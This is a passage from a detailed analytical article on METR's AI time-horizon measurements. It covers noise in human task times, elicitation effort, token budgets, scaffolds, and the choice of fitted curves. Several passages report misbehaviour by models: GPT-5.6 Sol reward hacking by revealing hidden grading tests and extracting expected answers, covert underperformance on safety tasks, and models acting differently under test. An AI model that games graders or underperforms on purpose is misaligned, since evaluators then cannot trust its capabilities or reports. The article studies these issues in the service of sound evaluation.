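METR tried two ways of measuring the problem in its March analysis. The simpler one was to cap every human time at eight hours, because several tasks probably do take at least that long. This lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by 10–15% and had less effect on older ones. Some models still had horizons above eight hours, which METR takes as a sign that a few wildly exaggerated times don't explain the high estimates. But the cap can't correct a two-hour task estimated at six hours, so it doesn't settle how large the bias is.

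The other method, SIMEX (short for "simulate and extrapolate"), adds noise to the data to estimate the effect of removing it. METR made 200 copies of the data and multiplied the human times in each by random factors, with about as much spread as it thinks the times already contain. It then refitted the success curves and repeated the process with other amounts of noise. For Claude Opus 4.6, METR's fitted trend implies that adding as much noise as it thinks is already in the data multiplies the 50% horizon by about 1.6. Removing the existing noise should therefore divide the horizon by about 1.6, lowering it from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes, a fall of 36%.

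Overall, METR estimates that a correction would lower the 50% horizons of frontier models by about 30%, but it can't rule out anything from no reduction to a 60% reduction. It estimates that 80% horizons would rise by about 20%, with a plausible range of 0 to 50%. The uncertainty is large because the effect differed so much between copies. Among copies with one extra dose of noise, the 95% range for Opus 4.6 ran from no change to an increase of 150%. The method also assumes that the trend continues backwards into a region where METR has no data, and that METR has measured the existing noise correctly.

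SIMEX made little difference to the 50% horizons of models before Opus 4.5. If a correction would lower the newest models' horizons by 30% and leave the older ones unchanged, METR has overcounted recent growth by about half a doubling. That error is small when spread over the years since 2019, but large in a comparison between Opus 4.6 and a model released a few months earlier.

### Whether the errors change the growth rate

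Supporters of the chart answered an earlier version of Witkin's article by arguing that a constant error in the human times would leave the doubling time unchanged. Witkin replies that the error isn't constant, because nobody can do a very short task much faster than the baseliners did, but specialists might do the long ones in a fraction of the time. If so, the true horizons of recent models would be much shorter and the true doubling time longer.

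By a rough calculation, this effect could raise the estimated doubling time from four and a half months to about six. The measured horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in February 2026, or nearly eight doublings in 35 months. If the human times were right for the short tasks but four times too long for the long ones, two of those doublings would disappear. That correction is substantial, but growth would still be exponential and fast. It does not support Witkin's conclusion that readers can learn nothing meaningful from the benchmark.

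METR did not comment before the article appeared. It concedes the point about context on its website, and in its March analysis it examined the noise in the human times, which Witkin had pointed out was missing from the published intervals. Witkin predicted that intervals for the human times would be "enormous", and METR's factors of three and four show that they are for single tasks. But the models' intervals widened by only 14% in ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, because much of the noise averages out across tasks.

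Witkin's concern about a biased sample is harder to dismiss. If the whole group were off by the same factor of 2.3, the size of error ErnestScribbler considered, the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 could really be 5 or 28 hours, though the doubling time would stay the same.

Counting failed attempts illustrates why doubling times moved by less than 10% in all of ErnestScribbler's variations. Even if the oldest model's horizon rose by 28% and the newest model's by 47%, the difference would add only a fifth of a doubling to the whole trend.

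The one bias that ErnestScribbler could not test is that METR may have given harder tasks to stronger baseliners. Stronger people finish sooner, so this would make the human times for long tasks too short compared with those for short tasks. METR's estimates of recent models' horizons would then be too low, and growth would be faster than METR reports, the reverse of Witkin's prediction. Something similar could happen even if METR assigned tasks at random, because only successful attempts count, and the people who succeed on the hardest tasks are likely to be the strongest. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check how it assigned the tasks.

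## How the effort put into testing a model changes its score

Even if METR knew exactly how long each task takes humans, it could get different time horizons for the same model by running the test differently. A model may fail a task because it lacks the ability, or because it ran out of tokens or its scaffold mishandled a file. All these failures count the same in the fitted curve, so elicitation is meant to remove the avoidable ones before the scored runs begin.

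### How METR prepares and runs a test

METR first gets the model to run properly. For an unreleased model, staff set up secure access and debug any unfamiliar behaviour in the developer's interface. For an open-source model, they look for a hosting company that runs it correctly and keeps no copy of METR's private tasks.

Staff then try the model on the small development set, choose a scaffold and fix spurious failures, which are those caused by the test setup. For example, when METR (2026) compared scaffolds in February, the scoring code rejected some correct answers because they contained spaces or line breaks, and METR had to rescore those runs. Using separate tasks for this stage prevents bias. If staff adjusted the prompts until the model passed the test tasks, the score would partly measure how well the prompts suited those tasks.

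Staff then run the model six times on each task in the full suite, within the token and time limits. The thousand or so runs could finish in a day, but in practice the software breaks or a task needs repair, so the whole process takes at least one to two weeks. At the end, staff look for reward hacking and check whether the model had enough tokens.

### When a score is a lower bound

A model that passes a task without cheating can do it in at least one setup. Better prompts, better tools or a bigger budget might turn some of its failures into passes, so a score is usually a lower bound on ability. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) recommends plotting the success rate against the number of tokens used. AISI's *More compute, more capability* explains that if the rate is still rising when the budget runs out, the model could probably have done better.

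Models may also behave differently when tested, or underperform without disclosing it. OpenAI (2026) describes an example of such underperformance in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*.

A score stops being a lower bound on a model's ability if some of the passes aren't genuine, either because reviewers missed a reward hack or because the model had seen the answers in training. It can also be too high if evaluators try many setups and publish only the best result, since the best of many noisy results is partly due to luck. A time horizon can be too long even if every pass is genuine, because it also depends on how long the tasks take humans. METR's own correction for noise in those times would lower the newest models' 50% horizons by about 30%.

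### Scaffolds and tools

Sceptics of METR's chart have asked whether models would do much better in Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents that Anthropic and OpenAI have built around their own models. METR mostly uses two general-purpose scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe. In ReAct, the model takes an action, receives the result and repeats. In Triframe, one copy of the model suggests a strategy before each action, several others propose actions, and further copies compare the proposals. Triframe then carries out the highest-rated action.

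In its February comparison, METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, then compared the horizons with its existing results. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of bootstrap samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Earlier trials with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max hadn't shown major improvements either.

Part of the explanation may be that people normally use Claude Code and Codex interactively, while METR's tasks are run without human involvement. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering to do more work, although there was no user to respond. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code reached the last step of a four-step plan, noticed that its solution was poor, and submitted it instead of going back.

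This is good evidence against a large hidden gain, at least for these models, but weaker evidence against a moderate one, because the suite has few long tasks. The METR researcher who ran the comparison thought that small changes to Claude Code, such as a prompt not to give up early, could make its agents moderately better. The researcher also thought that GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 tuned for coding, might do much better in Codex than GPT-5 had, but doubted that its horizon would be more than twice as long.

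The best scaffold may also differ between models. METR's preliminary results suggest that Opus 4.5 does better with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe. Using one scaffold for both would therefore underestimate one of them. Picking the best scaffold for each model measures ability more fairly but makes the test less uniform.

Larger effects have turned up outside software engineering. eWEEK (2026), a technology news outlet, describes an evaluation of Leni, an agent system for businesses. The full system beat its underlying model by 11 percentage points on a spreadsheet benchmark and by about 15 on GAIA, a test for general assistants. Most of the gain came from the combination of the scaffold, routing work between models, and specialist models. A step to verify answers added only 1.5 points.

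The separate effect of tools is harder to measure. GPT-5 did no better with Codex than with METR's scaffolds, although Codex has a more sophisticated file editor. AISI expects extra computing to help most where a model can check its own work, e.g. by running code or trying an exploit. If so, a larger token budget would raise scores more when the model also has tools for checking its work.

### Token budgets

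AISI has the clearest evidence that a small token budget can make a model look less capable than it is. With the security company Irregular, it gave models up to 50 million tokens per attempt at tasks that involve finding and exploiting security flaws. A model can't process that much text at once, so AISI's scaffold replaced older text with summaries. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models solved an additional 8% or so of the tasks when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

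Success rose by roughly the same number of percentage points with every doubling of the budget, so each further gain of that size takes twice as large a budget increase as the last. At this scale, runs were still inexpensive, averaging around $10 each, and none cost as much as $60. A thousand runs would cost about $10,000, far less than METR spent on human timings.

On the same cyber tasks, AISI estimated horizons at an 80% success rate with two token budgets. For the best models, the horizon rose from about two hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. For another recent model, it rose from around 40 minutes to four hours. The larger budget clearly lengthens the horizon, but the 14-hour figure is probably an extrapolation. When AISI described the task suite in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the longest task took 12 hours, and AISI warned that without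 the smaller cap, success rates were too high to calculate horizons at all.

Small token budgets lower horizons in particular, because longer tasks need more tokens and so are cut off first. For 78 of its own tasks and 211 of METR's, AISI compared the time a person needs with the fewest tokens any model had needed to succeed. The number of tokens rose roughly in proportion to human time. A task that takes a person a minute needs thousands of tokens, an hour-long task needs millions, and a week of work needs billions. One of AISI's simulated network attacks, The Last Ones, would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

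The rule is only approximate. The six longest tasks in AISI's cyber suite would each take a person eight hours or more, yet Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, passed all six on every attempt within a cap of 2.5 million tokens. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 always passed five of them within the cap, and always passed the sixth once AISI removed the cap.

Extra tokens don't help equally in every field. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six models on five benchmarks with token budgets well above the usual ones. They also let models submit more than one answer and gave credit if any was right. On HealthBench, which has graded scores, they used the best answer's score. The table shows the average gain in percentage points from each change.

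| Benchmark | Subject | Tokens, usual and raised | Gain from more tokens | Gain from more answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software repair | 16 million → 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 |
| TerminalBench | Command-line work | 7.3 million → 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| FrontierMath | Advanced maths | 1 million → 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 → 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 |
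| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 → 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 |

The two software benchmarks gained the least, partly because their usual budgets were already large and McFadyen and colleagues less than doubled them. A larger increase, from one million tokens to ten million, improved software scores by about 25%, according to AISI. HealthBench scores, however, showed almost no change with 600 times as many tokens, even though the benchmark's usual budget was tiny.

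METR's token budgets seem to have been large enough for the models of late 2025. In the scaffold comparison, METR gave Opus 4.5 8 million tokens per run and GPT-5 16 million. The success rate of Opus 4.5 in Claude Code hadn't clearly levelled off, so METR repeated the test with 32 million tokens, and the preliminary horizon barely changed. The large gains in AISI's cyber tests therefore don't imply that METR's software horizons were several times too short.

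### More attempts, or more chances

How extra attempts affect a score depends on how the evaluator combines them. METR averages its six runs, so adding more would make a model's success rate on each task more precise but would not tend to raise it. Other evaluators count a task as solved if any attempt succeeds, so extra attempts can raise the score but never lower it.

OpenAI's results on SRE-Bench, a test of working out what a program does without its source code, show how much extra attempts can raise a score. In its announcement of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that the model solved 88.0% of the tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four. The older GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% and 68.7%. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, Sol would have solved about 96% within four. It solved far fewer because it tended to fail the same tasks repeatedly, much as models do in METR's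 data.

Astra's lead over Sol in success rate hardly changed with extra attempts, going from about 32 points with one attempt to 31 with four. But the three extra attempts cut Astra's failure rate from 12% to 0.8%, and Sol's only from 44% to 31%. A logistic curve gives a result closer to the comparison of failure rates, because near the top of the scale a small gain in the success rate corresponds to a large gain in ability.

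A score based on the best of several attempts is realistic if someone can tell which attempt worked. This is easy for a security exploit, which either gains access or doesn't, but for other tasks it can be the hardest part. When McFadyen and colleagues told models whether each answer was correct, repeated attempts added 25.2 points to their scores on Humanity's Last Exam, compared with 9.3 points without that feedback.

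Even the lower figure counts correct answers that the model later abandoned. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer in the runs without feedback, scores fell on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. The best-of-many score overstates how well a model performs for someone who receives only the final answer.

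### How evaluators score reward hacking

METR uses language models and keyword searches to look for reward hacking, and staff also look for it by hand. Several human reviewers then read the flagged runs and decide which scores to change. METR's standard rule is to count a hacked run as a failure.

In June 2026, this rule almost entirely determined the result for GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with ReAct. On one task, Sol's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed the tests METR would use to grade it. On another, Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

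When METR counted these runs as failures, Sol had a 50% horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours. When METR counted them as successes, the horizon was more than 270 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. That interval was so wide because several of the most informative long tasks then had no data.

A few hacked runs can change a model's estimated horizon substantially. Suppose a model makes one attempt at each of ten tasks of the same length, passing three legitimately, failing four and hacking three. Its success rate is 30% if the hacks count as failures, 60% if they count as successes and 43% if the evaluator leaves them out. If the success rate falls by 10 points with each doubling of task length, as in the earlier illustration, the gap between 30% and 60% corresponds to three doublings, or a factor of eight in the horizon.

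Each of the three methods can bias the result. Counting hacks as successes rewards the model for fooling the grader. Leaving them out assumes that the model hacks easy and hard tasks equally often. If it mostly hacks the ones it can't do, the remaining tasks are too easy and the horizon comes out too long. Counting hacks as failures can make the horizon too short, because the model might have completed some of these tasks honestly if the shortcut hadn't been there. METR's rule is the most sensible if the aim is a lower bound, but it only works for hacks that reviewers find.

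METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded from OpenAI's other benchmark scores and the long-run trend that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models. METR also believes that elicitation choices, such as the prompts and the wording of tasks, can affect how often a model cheats.

The choice of rule also changes the estimate of growth. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February. Compared with that, a horizon of 11.3 hours for Sol would mean no progress in four months, while 270 hours would mean four and a half doublings.

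### Short tests before release

Evaluators often have limited time to test a model before its release. METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview during a limited window in March 2026 and estimated a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*.

For its successor, Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026) ran 38 of its hardest software tasks instead of the whole suite, hoping to find an upper bound on the model's abilities quickly. This required tasks that Mythos 5 would fail even with good elicitation, and METR didn't have enough of them. Mythos 5 generally did better than the early version of Mythos Preview and solved some tasks that no public model had solved. It still sometimes misread subtle instructions, and it chose poor measures of success on an open-ended research task.

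METR concluded that the results were consistent with a roughly on-trend advance. Because the test set no upper bound, the results were also consistent with an advance well above the trend, so METR's conclusion depended partly on a small amount of extra evidence from Anthropic. METR judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, and said that a more confident assessment would need more time, more tests and more information from the company.

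By the autumn, METR was relying more on information from developers. Its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 drew mainly on Anthropic's answers to a questionnaire, an interview with an Anthropic employee and scores on 212 benchmarks. METR (2026) also ran a few tests of its own over 10 business days. METR (2026) again had 10 business days of access to Claude Opus 5.5 and tested it on five tasks.

METR (2026) called Claude Mythos 5.2 "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks". METR based this mainly on information from Anthropic and a strong result on Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a restricted version of a competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR was uncertain, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development.

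These assessments can help judge whether a new model is dangerous, but they add little to a growth curve. A description such as "substantial step" can't be converted into hours, and a handful of tasks is too few to estimate the task length at which a model succeeds 50% of the time. Anthropic was also able to review and edit METR's summaries of its last three models before METR approved the final text.

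Testers may not have the final version of a model either. After its first tests of Mythos Preview, AISI received a newer version that did better. In three of ten attempts, the newer version completed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack that no model had completed before. A quick test of an early version will tend to understate the capabilities of the version the developer releases.

### What uneven effort does to the growth rate

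Under-elicitation makes a model's measured horizon too short, but its effect on the estimated growth rate depends on how much it differs between old and new models. In the earlier invented example, evaluators measured horizons of 25 minutes for Alder and 100 minutes for Larch, which came out a year later. If full effort would have given 50 and 200 minutes, the true doubling time is six months. The table shows four ways the evaluators might have fallen short of full effort.

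| Testing effort | Alder | Larch | Measured doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full effort for both | 50 minutes | 200 minutes | 6 months |
| Equally poor for both | 25 minutes | 100 minutes | 6 months |
| Poor for Alder, full for Larch | 25 minutes | 200 minutes | 4 months |
| New scaffold for Larch only | 33 minutes | 200 minutes | 4.6 months |
| Fixed budget that limits only Larch | 50 minutes | 100 minutes | 12 months |

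If evaluators elicit only half the true horizon from every model, the slope of the trend stays the same, as it does when every human task time is wrong by the same factor. Losing the same number of minutes from every model does change the slope. For example, if two models have true horizons of 50 and 200 minutes, taking 25 minutes off each leaves 25 and 175, so growth looks sevenfold instead of fourfold.

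If evaluators put more effort into testing each new model, some of the measured progress in AI will come from that extra effort. One model's 80% horizon on cyber tasks grew sixfold when AISI raised the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens. If AISI had used the small budget for older models and the large one for that model, the change in budget alone would have added more than two and a half doublings to the trend.

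Developers have an interest in helping evaluators get good results from their latest models. For example, OpenAI gave METR a guide to setting up Codex for METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol. But short access before release leaves evaluators less time for elicitation on the newest models. It isn't clear which effect is larger.

In the table, a new scaffold would have lengthened either model's horizon by half, but the evaluators used it only for Larch and never retested Alder. The chart therefore overstates growth if it is meant to compare the models themselves. If it is meant to track what people could do with AI at each date, the measured slope is right, because nobody had the new scaffold when Alder came out. It is rarely clear which of these a headline about "AI capabilities" refers to.

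This problem was probably small in METR's data up to early 2026, since neither Claude Code nor Codex clearly outperformed METR's own scaffolds. When METR re-estimated 14 models for TH1.1 and moved its tests from Vivaria to Inspect, the doubling time since 2019 stayed at about 196 days. The tasks changed at the same time, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of retesting, but it gives no sign that better testing would have greatly raised the old models' scores.

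Giving every model the same number of tokens is fair for many comparisons, but it makes capability growth look too slow. Older models tended to get stuck early and couldn't have used a larger budget, whereas newer ones keep making progress, so the same cap hides more of the newer models' ability.

AISI deliberately keeps the 2.5-million-token limit and a simple scaffold for its main series, so that results from different years are comparable and the best models don't pass everything. The trend for models of the past year was about 60% steeper when AISI recalculated it with 50 million tokens. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports doubling times of 40 to 50 days with the larger budget and 67 to 91 days with the smaller one. The size of the difference is uncertain because the newest models' horizons at the larger budget seem to be longer than AISI's longest task.

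McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing generations of models across a wide range of matched budgets instead of at a single limit. Readers could then see whether the newest models' scores were still rising when the evaluators stopped.

METR's test with 32 million tokens suggests that its token limits weren't slowing the measured trend much in early 2026, but the test covered only one model and no task longer than 30 hours. If AISI is right that models need billions of tokens to do a week of human work, such limits are much more likely to hold models back on the longer tasks that Kinniment and colleagues introduced in November.

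## How the choice of curve changes the result

METR estimates each AI model's horizon by fitting a curve to the model's passes and failures. It chose the logistic curve from the Larch example, which has two adjustable numbers for each model, the horizon h and the slope β. Other reasonable curves give similar horizons for most models. The results differ most for Claude Opus 4.6, because METR has few tasks hard enough to show where the model's success rate falls.

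### From the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon

The logistic formula is simpler in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

p / (1 − p) = (h / t)^β

An 80% success rate means odds of four to one, so (h / t)^β has to equal 4. Solving for the task's human time t gives

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 12 hours. With a slope of 0.58, about what METR's fit gives for Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon is 0.092 times as long, or 1.1 hours. With a slope of 0.8, it is 0.177 times as long, or 2.1 hours. A modest increase in the slope therefore nearly doubles the 80% horizon while the 50% horizon stays the same.

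Horizons at higher success rates depend even more on the slope. For 99% success the odds are 99 to one, so 1/99 replaces 1/4 in the formula. The same model would have a 99% horizon of 16 seconds with the flatter slope and 2 minutes 18 seconds with the steeper one. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. It expects 99% horizons to grow much as the 50% and 80% horizons do, whose trends are very similar.

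### The regularization mistake

Maximum likelihood estimation finds the values of h and β whose curve makes the observed results most probable. Each pass adds log p to a total called the log-likelihood, and each failure adds log(1 − p), with less weight for tasks from large families. The best curve has the highest log-likelihood.

Until 3 March 2026, METR's program maximised something slightly different:

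10 × log-likelihood − β²

The β² term is the regularization, a penalty on steep slopes. METR had no good reason to pull its slopes towards zero, and the penalty made every curve a little too flat.

A flatter curve lengthens the 50% horizon of a strong model. The penalty applied only to the slope, so the program could still adjust h until the predicted total number of passes matched the actual total. Suppose a model passes nearly all the short tasks and about half of the longest ones. A flatter curve predicts fewer passes on the short tasks, so it must predict more on the long ones to keep the total the same, and its predicted pass rate falls to 50% at a longer task length. For a weak model that fails most of the suite, flattening the curve shortens the horizon.

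Joel Becker remembered a horizon of 14.5 hours for Opus 4.6, which was probably the figure before the correction, since the corrected figure of 12 hours is 17% lower. The correction shortened recent models' 50% horizons by up to about 20%, which is a third of a doubling, or five to six weeks of progress if horizons double every four months. The penalty had also made 80% horizons generally too short, especially for older models. It remains in METR's code but has no practical effect, because the program now multiplies the log-likelihood by 100,000 instead of 10.

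### How failures on easy tasks lengthen the horizon

Fixing the mistake left a related problem. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but even strong models occasionally fail them. Maximum likelihood heavily penalises confident predictions that are wrong. The penalty for a failure is about ten times as large when the predicted success rate is 99.9% as when it is 50%. The fitting program can reduce this penalty by flattening the curve, which again lengthens a strong model's 50% horizon.

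To show how the shape of the fitted curve affects the estimate, METR changed every failure by Opus 4.6 on tasks under 15 minutes to a success. Although the altered results were strictly better, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to just over two hours. These figures imply that the curve's slope rose from about 0.6 to more than 0.9.

No other model's 50% horizon fell much in this test. METR thinks this is probably because Opus 4.6 is closest to the upper end of the suite's task lengths, so mistakes on short tasks have more effect on where its curve crosses 50%. A broken short task that nobody could pass might therefore make the best model look more capable. Dropping tasks of about a minute or less changes horizons by under 10%, so most of the distortion probably comes from tasks that take one to 15 minutes.

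### The other curves METR tried

METR fitted 11 alternatives that should be less sensitive to these failures. One multiplies every predicted success rate by 0.995, so that even the easiest task has a small chance of failure. METR loosely based this number on research suggesting that people fail trivial tasks once in every 100 to 200 attempts. Others use curves with thicker tails, such as the Weibull curve from survival analysis, or minimise squared errors so that a confident but wrong prediction has less effect on the fit. Four of the 11, including a simple rolling average, assume no particular formula for the curve.

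Opus 4.6's estimated horizon varied with the choice of curve by a factor of about 1.5 at 50% success and 2 at 80%. Compared with METR's standard fit, other reasonable curves lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

The table compares four of the curves for Opus 4.6, before and after METR's correction for noise in the human times. The uncorrected figures for the three alternatives are calculated from the percentage changes METR published.

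| Curve | 50% horizon | 50%, noise corrected | 80% horizon | 80%, noise corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, separate slopes (METR's standard) | 12.0 hours | 7.6 hours | 70 minutes | 76 minutes |
| Logistic with 99.5% ceiling | 11.2 hours | 7.1 hours | 77 minutes | 85 minutes |
| Weibull | 11.2 hours | 6.8 hours | 68 minutes | 74 minutes |
| Logistic, one shared slope | 8.4 hours | 7.9 hours | 96 minutes | 90 minutes |

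METR compared the curves by cross-validation, which tests how well each curve predicts results not used to fit it. For each model, METR left out each family of tasks in turn, fitted the curve to the rest, and predicted the model's success on the omitted family. Leaving out single tasks would have made the test too easy, because the model's result on a similar task in the same family could have indicated its result on the omitted one.

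The shared-slope curve made the best predictions on both of METR's measures of error. It gives each model its own horizon but uses one slope for all of them, about 0.84 judging by the table. Estimating a separate slope for each model seems to add more noise than information. But a shared slope fixes every model's 80% horizon at about a fifth of its 50% horizon, so the curve can't represent a model that is unusually reliable. The Weibull curve and most of the logistic ones predicted about equally well, so cross-validation doesn't determine which of those is right.

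A shared slope would lower the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 by about half a doubling and those of older models generally by less, so recent growth would look somewhat slower. The correction for noise has a similar effect, but the two reductions largely overlap. After the correction, the four curves give 50% horizons within about an hour of each other, and the shared slope gives the longest instead of the shortest.

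Nearly all of these choices lower the estimate for Opus 4.6. If METR also leaves out the public tasks, the corrected 50% horizon is 5 hours 20 minutes with its standard curve and 5 hours 36 minutes with a shared slope. Both are at the bottom of the bootstrap interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR correctly concludes that reasonable choices generally keep the estimate inside the interval, but those choices also make the lower part of the interval much more believable than the upper part.

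### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

METR assumes in all its logistic fits that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on METR's results for 26 AI models and 228 tasks.

The simpler of their two statistical models keeps the shared slope but replaces the logarithm of human time with a spline, a flexible curve made of smoothly joined pieces. The spline can bend, but it can't fall as tasks get longer, and it has the same shape for every AI. METR had tried splines, but they didn't beat the shared-slope curve, probably because METR fitted a separate spline to each AI and so had much less data for each.

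The other is an item response model in which a task's difficulty has three parts: one predicted from how long the task takes humans, one shared by all tasks in its family, and one specific to the task. Two 20-minute tasks can therefore differ in difficulty, which METR's formula does not allow.

In both models, difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rises. An AI that can do 3-minute tasks therefore needs little improvement to do 30-minute ones. Going from 30 minutes to five hours is also a tenfold increase in horizon, but it takes a much larger gain in ability. In Nguyen and Fithian's estimates, an AI with a 4-minute horizon and one with a 15-minute horizon likewise have similar chances of success at every task length.

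To check that the bend wasn't just a result of using more flexible curves, they divided the task families into five groups and predicted each group from the other four. They judged the predictions with four scores, including two aimed specifically at the 50% and 80% horizons, and weighted the tasks in three ways. Both of their models did better than the shared-slope curve on all 12 combinations of score and weighting, and the shared-slope curve did better than METR's standard curve on 11.

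Most of the improvement came from AIs of the GPT-4 era with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. Some of their new horizons are outside METR's original 95% intervals. The three curves nearly coincide for the strongest AIs, so the finding matters more for interpreting the chart's history than for judging current capabilities. Growth since models passed a half-hour horizon is easier to interpret, because each doubling beyond that point requires a roughly similar gain in ability.

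The item response model also gives each AI an ability score that doesn't depend on minutes. After rescaling, these scores match METR's published horizons almost exactly, more closely than the model's own time horizons do. Nguyen and Fithian suggest that METR may have been measuring general ability on the suite and expressing it in minutes. *How to game the METR plot* similarly observes that accuracy on the HCAST tasks alone predicts the trend in horizons. If so, the steady rise on the chart reflects a real rise in ability, which is also steady, but METR's conversion to human time is unreliable between 2 and 30 minutes.

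Nguyen and Fithian warn that difficulty might flatten out or steepen again for tasks longer than 30 hours, and that checks on a straight-line model wouldn't reveal either change. This matters for the longer tasks that Kinniment and colleagues added in November. If difficulty flattens out at, say, 40 hours, a small improvement in the models could make horizons rise sharply.

### The dispute over 80% horizons

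A more serious criticism is also based on differences between tasks of the same length. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, claimed that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long.

An 80% horizon could be the task length at which a model has an 80% chance of succeeding on a task of typical difficulty, which Moss calls the typical horizon. It could also be the length at which the model succeeds on 80% of all tasks of that length, easy and hard, which Moss calls the marginal horizon. Someone about to give an AI a task of unknown difficulty needs the marginal horizon.

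Suppose a model has an 80% chance of success on a typical one-hour task. Suppose also that a third of one-hour tasks are typical, a third are easier, with a 98% chance, and a third are harder, with a 25% chance. The average is 68%, so the typical 80% horizon is an hour but the marginal one is shorter. The hard tasks lower the average by about 18 points, while the easy ones raise it by only 6, because an 80% chance can rise by at most 20 points. If the model instead had a 50% chance on a typical task, the same differences in difficulty would give 92% on the easy tasks and 8% on the hard ones. The average would still be 50%, so the two definitions agree for the 50% horizon.

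Moss fitted an item response model to METR's data and found a large spread in difficulty. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the typical 80% horizon was 21 minutes and the marginal 80% horizon was 0.8 minutes, compared with the roughly 15 minutes METR had reported. For the best models, the marginal horizon was about 6 minutes. Moss admitted that this sounded short compared with experience of using them.

Thomas Kwa replied that METR's method is closer to the marginal definition. METR fits its curve to every run on every task, so the hard one-hour tasks already lower the success rate at one hour. A wide spread in difficulty flattens the fitted curve, which shortens the 80% horizon. Moss then withdrew the claim that METR computes the typical horizon, but doubted that METR's curve captures the marginal horizon.

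METR's alternative curves provide a more direct test. One of them, LOESS, follows the observed success rate as tasks get longer, giving most weight to tasks of similar length and assuming nothing about how difficulty varies. If METR's figure for Opus 4.6 were ten times too long, the success rate would drop to 80% at about seven minutes. METR's noise-corrected figure implies a LOESS estimate of a little over an hour for the 80% horizon, almost the same as the standard curve's.

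The other evidence suggests that METR's 80% horizons are too short. METR's alternative curves raise them by as much as 100%, and its correction for noise raises them by around 20%. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar item response model, also using the marginal definition, and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent models. In Nguyen and Fithian's tests, the shared-slope curve predicted better than METR's standard curve on the scores aimed at 80% success, and it gives Opus 4.6 a longer 80% horizon.

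The statistician guessed that Moss had counted errors in the human times as differences in difficulty, since a four-hour task wrongly estimated at one hour looks like an unusually hard one-hour task. The statistician avoided much of this by treating timed and estimated tasks separately, while Moss used a single spread for both. Moss agreed that this could explain the short horizons, and had already warned that treating the human times as exact could affect the results.

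Moss is right that an 80% horizon should account for hard tasks, but the claim of a tenfold overstatement is unjustified. Even an overstatement that large would affect the level of the trend much more than its slope. Moss's doubling time was 4.3 months, close to METR's, and with the shorter 80% horizons, models would reach a given horizon length only a year or two later.

### Reading the curve as a rate of failure

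A different approach is to explain why success falls with task length. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an AI agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning that it has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured by the time a person would need, however far it has got. One rationale, given in the version published by Forethought, is that a task has many steps and a mistake at any of them can end the attempt.

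With a constant hazard, success falls off like radioactive decay, and the 50% horizon is the half-life:

p = (1/2)^(t / h)

Under a decay curve, an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would complete a quarter of 24-hour tasks and an eighth of 36-hour ones. Its 80% horizon would be 3.9 hours and its 99% horizon about 10 minutes. The logistic curve with a slope of 0.58 gives much shorter horizons, 1.1 hours and 16 seconds, because the decay curve has no separate slope to fit and falls more steeply around its midpoint.

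Ord found that this simple rule fitted the original data well, but gave it up in February 2026 after another researcher fitted Weibull curves, which allow the hazard to change during a task. The hazard is constant if the parameter k is 1, falls if k is less than 1 and rises if k is more than 1. Every AI model had a k below 1, typically around 0.6, and the human baseliners had a k of about 0.37. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord concluded that agents become less likely to fail as they get further into a task. A falling hazard implies more success than the constant-hazard rule on tasks longer than the 50% horizon, and less on shorter tasks.

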